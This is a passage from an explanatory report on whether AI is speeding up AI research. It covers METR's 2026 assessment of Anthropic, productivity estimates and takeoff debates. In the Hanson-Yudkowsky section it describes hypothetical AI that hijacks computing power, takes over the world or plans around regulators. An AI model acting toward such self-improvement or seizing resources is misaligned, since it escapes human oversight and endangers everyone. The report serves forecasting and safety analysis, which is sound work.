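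Gundlach and colleagues carried out part of this programme for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the study that found algorithmic gains to depend on scale. They trained models of different sizes with older and newer methods, and estimated that two changes accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. The estimate relies on extrapolating to larger models, and the study didn't separate the effect of better training data.

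No published trial appears to have randomly assigned computing budgets to human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to the reverse experiment, in which chip time stayed fixed and an AI researcher had to think more. When Opus 5.0 had to keep working while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

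AI could also replace experiments with more thought if it learned to predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the score will stay the same and making the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

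## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies have used several generations of models to help build later ones, so their records, unlike experiments with a single model, can show whether progress speeds up as the models improve. Anthropic has published some of its records and let METR examine many more. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. A year at double the old pace could be a one-time speed-up or the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

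### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training, and records of code output and of spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

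METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress using AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that the best score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae explains. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

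Based on all the evidence it saw, METR also thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR. It regarded a large acceleration as surprising because research gets harder and depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would probably have had to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

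METR is confident that computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, because its growth had not sped up. If the amount Anthropic used tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it contributed to progress in both periods but can't explain why progress was faster in the second.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% increase, it has multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

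Most of this gain came from AI helping people. METR found that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

METR tentatively found that no major bottleneck would stop progress over the next 12 months. This finding covered computing power for experiments, the input economic models disagree about most. But Anthropic keeps adding chips, which may be why it would have enough for next year's experiments. The finding therefore doesn't show that research could keep speeding up with a fixed number of chips.

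### Why the estimate could be wrong

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and state that they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The evidence was also open to several interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it.

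Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors and show other developers how to go faster. This reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR arrived at 80%.

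Another reason for doubt is that the index mainly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. In controlled tests, Claude Opus 4.8 came close to expert level when it had a known score to improve but failed at open research questions. The rate of improvement on AECI could therefore have doubled without research judgement improving any faster than before.

METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year look fast. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that period, but 14 points would have been more typical. A 19-point rise in a year would then be about 1.4 times the usual pace, rather than 1.9 times.

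The estimate could also be too low. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, and an average over a year partly hides such a rise. AECI has sometimes understated how quickly the models' practical effects were growing.

### What AI does at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

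Claude has improved quickly at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup. How much a model can gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is, and Opus 4.8 gained far less on the NanoGPT code, which was already heavily optimised.

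Favaro and Clark also describe a more open-ended project, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

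Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

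The test used only moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An AI that chose every step would improve some bad decisions but might replace many good ones. The test is still useful for comparing models, and it suggests that their research decisions are improving.

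Faster coding has also exposed other limits. Anthropic's staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and they have more new ideas than they can pursue. Favaro and Clark still argue that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each person can direct much more work. That explains why the company would move faster but not why its pace would keep rising, because the work left to people would eventually set the limit.

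### Why self-reported gains are larger than the company's

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October figure came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

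People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. AI slowed programmers down in METR's early-2025 trial, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, from February 2026, for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

An accurate answer can still mislead if it counts work that nobody would have done without AI. Favaro and Clark report that Claude made more than 800 fixes in one month, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. They include these fixes among the work that would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes were not delaying the research by four years before AI could make them.

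Suppose a researcher does ordinary work for four days and spends a fifth directing an AI that builds software tools. Building the tools by hand would have taken 20 days, so the week's work would have taken 24 days without AI. The researcher can truthfully report that AI made the work almost five times as fast. But if the tools are worth only as much as one day of ordinary work, the company has gained nothing.

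METR (2026) found a similar difference in its survey of technical workers, who reported a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work but a median threefold gain in speed. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its March poll by asking about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway, though the poll still relied on quick estimates.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter definition of the gain from AI. It defines the gain as how much faster all of the company's technical staff would have to work without AI, in everything from coding to meetings, for research to progress at the same pace. Redwood guessed that this figure was only about 1.55 times for Mythos Preview.

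### From more code to faster progress

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated what an eightfold increase in code would mean for research. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI did nothing to speed up the other half. In a standard economic model, the increase in each researcher's output is then the square root of the increase in code:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

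Research also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa used a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power has an exponent of 0.45. With the same computing power as before, research speeds up by:

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

An eightfold increase in code therefore becomes less than a twofold increase in the pace of research.

The first result hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If extra code is a poor replacement, people spend less time coding as AI takes over, which leaves far more time for everything else. They would then have to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they spend more time coding, and about five times the speed is enough. In both cases, researchers' output rises between 2.7- and 3-fold.

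The quality of the code matters more. If AI uses almost twice as many lines as people do for the same task, Kwa's estimate for researchers falls to between 1.8- and 2.1-fold. Researchers may also be writing code of little value because AI has made it easy or fun. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

Redwood Research extends the calculation from research to AI progress as a whole. It estimates that about two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Even if staff really worked four times as fast, AI progress would then be only about 1.75 times as fast.

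Applied in reverse to METR's result, the same formula implies that staff would have to work almost four times as fast for AI to have raised the overall pace 1.7-fold. That is well below the twelvefold gain they reported. But Redwood Research is unsure how strongly research depends on labour. It considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and these would require gains of about threefold and elevenfold respectively. If research depends mostly on computing power, the October polls could therefore be nearly right about individual researchers, but they would still greatly overstate the effect on the company.

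### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work rose during 2026. In April, it reported that AI was far from doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it was seeing. Redwood Research thought that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. By October, self-reported gains had tripled, from fourfold to twelvefold, and METR's estimate of the overall pace was already close to double, so Anthropic had probably overestimated the gain needed.

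In August, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, though the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

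In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had raised the related concern that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could do all the work itself. The autumn findings fit this possibility well, because the pace roughly doubled while people still directed the work.

Anthropic has a safety threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) dates the filing to 10 November. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya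 Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

If the test is a doubling due to AI, Anthropic falls slightly short by METR's central estimates, which attribute only about a 1.7-fold increase to AI. The uncertainty is large enough that the true increase could be above or below a doubling. Meeting the threshold wouldn't imply self-sustaining acceleration, because a one-time doubling would meet it.

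OpenAI has said it is "making strong progress" towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal and doesn't show how much AI has already sped up OpenAI's research.

### A one-time speed-up or the start of something faster

METR's 1.9-fold estimate is an average since October 2025, so it is consistent with very different patterns of change. Anthropic's pace may have jumped to 1.9 times its old level and stayed there, or risen steadily from its old level to 2.8 times that level. The table shows what each pattern would mean for the following year if it continued.

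| | Pace in October 2025 | Pace in October 2026 | Average that year | Average the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Steady rise | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

If the pace jumped only once, each later year would also bring about two years of progress at the old pace, but if it kept rising, the second year would bring almost four.

Even a one-time jump would be a large change. If AECI scores, like ECI scores, rise roughly with the logarithm of training computing power, gaining twice as many points a year means the percentage growth rate has roughly doubled.

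Part of the increase probably can't be repeated. Claude's share of Anthropic's code has grown from a few percent to more than 80%, and it can't pass 100%. A new kind of model can also cause a jump. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models did this when AI capabilities accelerated earlier.

Unreleased models provide some evidence that the rate of AI progress is still rising. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise steady rate of progress. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation. However, those models cover only a few months, and a brief run of better-than-expected models can look like a change in the trend.

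A rising pace could also come from more resources. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but training is only one use of chips. Anthropic could have moved more chips to experiments or used them to run more AI agents. Its November filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Spending on this scale could speed up progress for years without making it self-sustaining.

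Several measurements would help to tell the two possibilities apart:

| Measurement | After a one-time speed-up | In a self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement each quarter, including unreleased models | Levels off | Keeps rising |
| Pace after subtracting the effects of extra chips and staff | Levels off or falls | Keeps rising |
| Gain in research effort from each new model | Too small to offset the growing difficulty of research | Large enough to more than offset it |
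| Time from using a new model in research to finishing its successor | Stays about the same | Probably gets shorter |
| Progress on open-ended research | May lag behind progress on scored tasks | Keeps up, unless scored tasks are enough to improve AI |

Quarterly figures are the easiest for companies to publish. Researchers could use them to repeat Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves and include unreleased models. But only the second measurement directly matches the definition of self-sustaining acceleration. Companies would have to report how many chips they use for training, experiments and running AI agents, because otherwise moving chips between these uses could look like an effect of better AI.

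For the third, companies could randomly give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one. METR's programmers resisted working without AI, but they might accept a model only six months old. By comparing the teams' results, a company could estimate how much each new model adds and whether it reaches the threshold of roughly 15% more research effort per ECI point.

The time per round is harder to infer from the dates when models finish training. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished within about three months of each other, but their training runs may have overlapped, so Model 2 may have contributed little to Model 4. To measure a full round, a company would have to record when researchers began using a model and when they finished training the first successor that the model substantially helped design.

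## Forecasts and the disagreement over a rapid transition

Company records can show how fast AI systems improve, but not how fast the rest of the world changes as a result. A drug that an AI designs in an afternoon still has to go through years of trials, whereas an AI company can start using a better coding model internally the day training ends.

Writers on the subject use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. People rarely specify when a takeoff begins or ends, and one person may be timing changes in AI while another is timing changes in the economy, so they can disagree about the speed of a takeoff even when they agree about the technology.

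### The 2008 debate over a sudden takeoff

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a jump they called "foom".

Yudkowsky's main argument concerned systems that improve their own ability to make improvements. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared this to reinvesting the interest from bonds, which makes your income grow each year, rather than spending it, which leaves your income the same. Human brains have stayed much the same while improving technology, whereas an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking. Yudkowsky expected this self-improvement either to "peter out rapidly" or to take off. He thought an outcome in between was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

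The equation for self-improvement allows more intermediate outcomes than Yudkowsky suggested. At p = 1.1, for example, a runaway whose first doubling takes 12 months still takes about 15 years in total, so people would have time to watch it. One commenter on the post also pointed out that compound growth can have any rate, and that Yudkowsky had not estimated the rate.

Yudkowsky avoided numbers on purpose, because he expected jumps and bottlenecks that no model could predict. Another commenter asked how he could then rule out a takeoff lasting six months or more. He replied that human timescales are a small part of the range of possible speeds, so AI would probably be much slower or much faster. But as the commenter answered, AI starts out at a human pace because people do the early work and build its parts, so its early speed isn't a random draw from that range.

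Yudkowsky also described possible causes of a sudden jump, including a windfall of computing power. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to complete its next improvements. If it then rented or hijacked 10,000 times as much computing power, it would need only five years, even if the extra power made it just ten times as fast. Such a windfall was easier to imagine in 2008, when Yudkowsky had a small project in mind. Today's leading AI companies already use so many chips that another 10,000-fold increase would be very hard to find.

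A second possible cause was a threshold in the design of minds. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and have similar brains but almost no technology, so a few further changes to an AI might make it far more capable. Yudkowsky considered the comparison only light evidence, because humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for many changes to build up. He expected the real takeoff to start when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook.

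### Hanson's reply

Hanson asked why this was more plausible than the business plan of UberTool, an imaginary company that would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements secret, and emerge once it could dominate most industries.

Hanson thought the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

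Yudkowsky thought the difference was how directly a system's output feeds back into the system. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains as before.

Hanson also objected to the size of the jump. He took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week, and he guessed that this would take some sixty doublings of its capability, or one every 2.8 hours. He argued that technologies often speed each other up, but that once every factor is included, the result is usually exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

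Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of work before the critical point. After that, he expected capability to rise by two to six orders of magnitude until the AI could build molecular machines, and then to rise further. He added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

The two-year version is much less extreme. Two to six orders of magnitude is about 7 to 20 doublings, so each doubling would take between five weeks and three and a half months. Algorithmic efficiency that triples every year doubles about every seven and a half months, so the two-year version would need doublings two to six times as fast.

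A two-year transition also gives other people time to react. Hanson argued that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented.

There was also disagreement over whether one project could stay that far ahead. Hanson observed that one form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided outcomes, mainly because information leaked to competitors. Information also leaks between AI companies, which publish some of their research and hire each other's staff. But they may become more secretive as the stakes rise, as Anthropic was with METR's report.

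### How the debate looks in 2026

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky expected deep insights into the architecture of minds to matter most, but large companies built the leading systems by adding chips, data and many small improvements, which is closer to Hanson's account of innovation.

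Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to being right about how AI would acquire knowledge. He argued that intelligence depends on the ability to learn, and he dismissed Cyc, a project Hanson had defended, in which people entered facts into a computer by hand. Today's models learn mostly from huge collections of data.

Yudkowsky's central prediction, a runaway jump in AI intelligence ("foom"), remains untested. He tied the jump to AI that can do AI theory as people do, and current systems still fail at open-ended research. No such jump has followed at Anthropic, though AI now does a lot of the work there and the pace of progress has roughly doubled.

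### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over arguing for a gradual takeoff in 2018. His definition of "slow", quoted by AI Impacts, is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubles within two.

The definition concerns the order of two events, both of which would require growth far above the current rate. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year, and doubling it in one year would take 100%.

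*A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the point with a simple economy in which AI can do everything people do and its output triples every year. The table adds human output, which grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1 | 90 | |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
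| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. Yet in the four years from year 1 to year 5, growth rises from the rate of a fast-growing developing country to a doubling in a single year.

The dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff is AI output roughly tripling each year. If it grew tenfold a year, total output would double within one year before it had doubled over four, and the takeoff would be fast. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though revenue is only a rough guide to how much AI produces.

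*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar forecast. Davidson's model predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The essay compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

### Whether weaker AI changes the world first

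Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because people usually build a worse version of something before a better one. If a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI is itself very powerful, it should transform the economy before the better version arrives. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this reasoning online. Yudkowsky accepted that every technology has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced little power. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the biology behind human intelligence but have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet.

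Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do try to make each system useful, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason AI might differ from evolution but does not show that it will.

Since 2021, AI models have become more useful much as Christiano expected. Each generation has had more paying customers than the last, and no final component turned useless models into useful ones.

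Yudkowsky's forecast for the wider economy has held up better so far. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly killed everyone, because regulation and reluctance would keep weaker systems from having much effect. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. Most firms have seen no effect from AI, according to the 2026 survey of executives.

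Yudkowsky's view predicts this for the years before a takeoff, but so do views on which no takeoff ever comes. Christiano's four-year doubling could also still begin. The definition of a slow takeoff does limit which forecasts are compatible, though. If a one-year doubling of world output is to begin in 2030, a slow takeoff requires growth averaging 19% a year from 2026 until then. Anyone who expects a one-year doubling to begin by 2030 must therefore expect either extraordinary growth almost immediately or a fast takeoff.

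### Fast AI and slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise two opposing views. The first is that superintelligence would remove every obstacle, an assumption they find among AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. The second is that existing professions, rules and organisations are fixed, so technology has to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to identify the obstacles and reform those that serve no good purpose.

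Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, making discovery instantaneous would cut the wait from twelve years to eight. The number of new drugs could rise by a much larger proportion, since hospitals can test many at once, but only if they find enough patients and staff. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask what would make testing faster, such as replacing some of it with computer simulation.

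In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming agents. They argued that the use of a technology lags behind its invention, by decades in some safety-critical areas.

This argument is strong for medicine, law and construction, where people have to approve or carry out the work. It is weaker for AI research, because a company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use a new model in its own laboratory. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy changed slowly.

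Yudkowsky's vaccine example involves the same obstacles, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks they hold AI back only until it is powerful enough to get around them, so a long period of slow adoption could end suddenly. Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to keep shaping the outcome even when AI is very capable. The history of past technologies can't settle this disagreement, because none of those technologies could plan a way around a regulator.

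### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI may also improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for research to keep accelerating.

In practice, the division may be between tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as writing mathematical proofs and code, and tasks with answers that are harder to check, such as planning a business strategy.

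Algorithmic efficiency could grow faster and faster while growth in broad capabilities slows. Suppose each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 15%, as happens at p = 1.2, but also makes further efficiency gains 19% less useful for broad capabilities, perhaps because data on those tasks are scarce. Growth in broad capabilities then slows by about 7% per doubling. After ten doublings, efficiency is growing four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing only half as fast.

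The acceleration in efficiency would be self-sustaining, but it would not make AI far better than people at most kinds of work. The effects could still be large, since programming and mathematics matter to many industries. Cunningham and colleagues also think that progress on narrow tasks might eventually lead to progress on the others. For example, an AI that was excellent at designing algorithms might find one that learns from far fewer examples.

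The same unevenness can occur within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making finished models run faster, which takes few resources to check, than with designing new types of network, which takes many. Some of the easy targets also have limited room for improvement, so AI could exhaust those gains quickly. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double its speed.

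Early results are consistent with this view. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research as new models appear, which should show whether broad abilities are catching up.

### What unautomated tasks do to the economy

Charles Jones, the economist behind the equation for how research produces ideas, argued in 2026 that the tasks AI has not yet automated will hold back total output, because most products need many kinds of work and more of one kind rarely makes up for a lack of another.

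Suppose software makes up 2% of an economy and AI makes it free. The people who used to write software can do other work, so output rises by about 2%. Output wouldn't rise further even if the software became a million times better, because the economy would still need farmers, nurses and builders.

The table extends this example to larger shares. It assumes that every kind of work is essential, that AI does its share at no cost, and that everyone it replaces moves to the remaining work.

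| Share of work AI does | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

This helps to explain how AI can be very good at programming yet barely show up in economic statistics. But the last rows weaken the argument against explosive growth. If AI automated half of the remaining human work every year, output would double every year, even though human work would always be the bottleneck.

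Jones's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect modest effects early on. Whether growth stays modest depends on how long it takes to automate the last tasks. Physical work may take longest, because it needs robots as well as intelligence, and the robots have to be built. The table also leaves out the cost of the chips and electricity that AI needs.

### Political limits

Governments could also slow AI deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment even if AI met the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration.

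The effect of regulation depends on what governments restrict. A ban on AI doctors would delay changes in medicine, but it would slow AI research only by reducing the revenue companies have to spend on chips. A limit on the size of training runs or the supply of chips would slow research directly, but if it covered too few countries, the work could move elsewhere.

Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that governments would react forcefully even to obvious warning signs. He cited the Covid pandemic, when the US drug regulator kept to its usual slow pace and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. That is evidence that governments adapt slowly. Slow approval would still delay the use of AI in medicine, but limiting AI research would require new rules. Governments would have time to write them during a takeoff lasting several years, but not during one lasting a few weeks.

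### What forecasters have predicted

In 2025, METR ran a pilot study to collect forecasts systematically, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Its summary notes that in some economic models, years of progress are compressed into months once AI automates AI research. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions.

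METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026. If the pace rose steadily over the year, it will pass the threefold mark around the end of 2026, but if it jumped only once, that mark is still far off. The superforecasters' 8% looks too low in either case, because almost half of the increase needed has already happened with more than two years left, though this evidence comes from only one company.

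According to the pilot study's summary, AI might match human researchers at challenging months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends continue. That forecast now looks cautious for software. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, fewer than three and a half doublings from the 16-hour time horizon of May 2026. At one doubling every 131 days, AI would reach that length in about 15 months, though with only 50% success. It might take much longer to do so on harder research projects.

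Other informed observers also underestimated the pace. Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's central estimates imply a factor of about 1.7 at Anthropic. The doubling came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. A single year's result doesn't validate the rest of that scenario, in which progress becomes far faster.

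Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has given a 60% chance that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028. He was forecasting automation, while METR asked about speed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, but his company's value depends on rapid progress.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them about a version of the intelligence explosion argument. It held that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. Most of those asked thought there was at least an about even chance that the argument was broadly correct. The question assumed that research would be automated, so the answers don't indicate when an explosion might begin. They also predate the coding agents and the measured speed-up at Anthropic.

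### The questions that divide the forecasters

Most of these disagreements depend on things that people can observe over the next few years.

| Question | Evidence for a sudden transition | Evidence for a gradual one |
|---|---|---|
| How long can one AI project stay ahead? | The leader's advantage grows with each model | Rivals match each new model within months |
| What happens as AI takes over the last research tasks? | Progress speeds up sharply as the human share approaches zero | New bottlenecks appear and the pace levels off |
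| Do abilities on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones? | New models improve at both together | The gap keeps growing |
| Does weaker AI raise economic growth first? | World output stays on trend while AI approaches full automation of research | World growth climbs towards 19% a year before AI reaches that point |
| Can AI get around slow institutions? | AI achieves large effects without waiting for people to approve or adopt it | Trials, construction and regulation still set the pace |
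| Can governments act in time? | AI passes from assistant to independent researcher before new rules take effect | Enforceable limits on training or chips come first |
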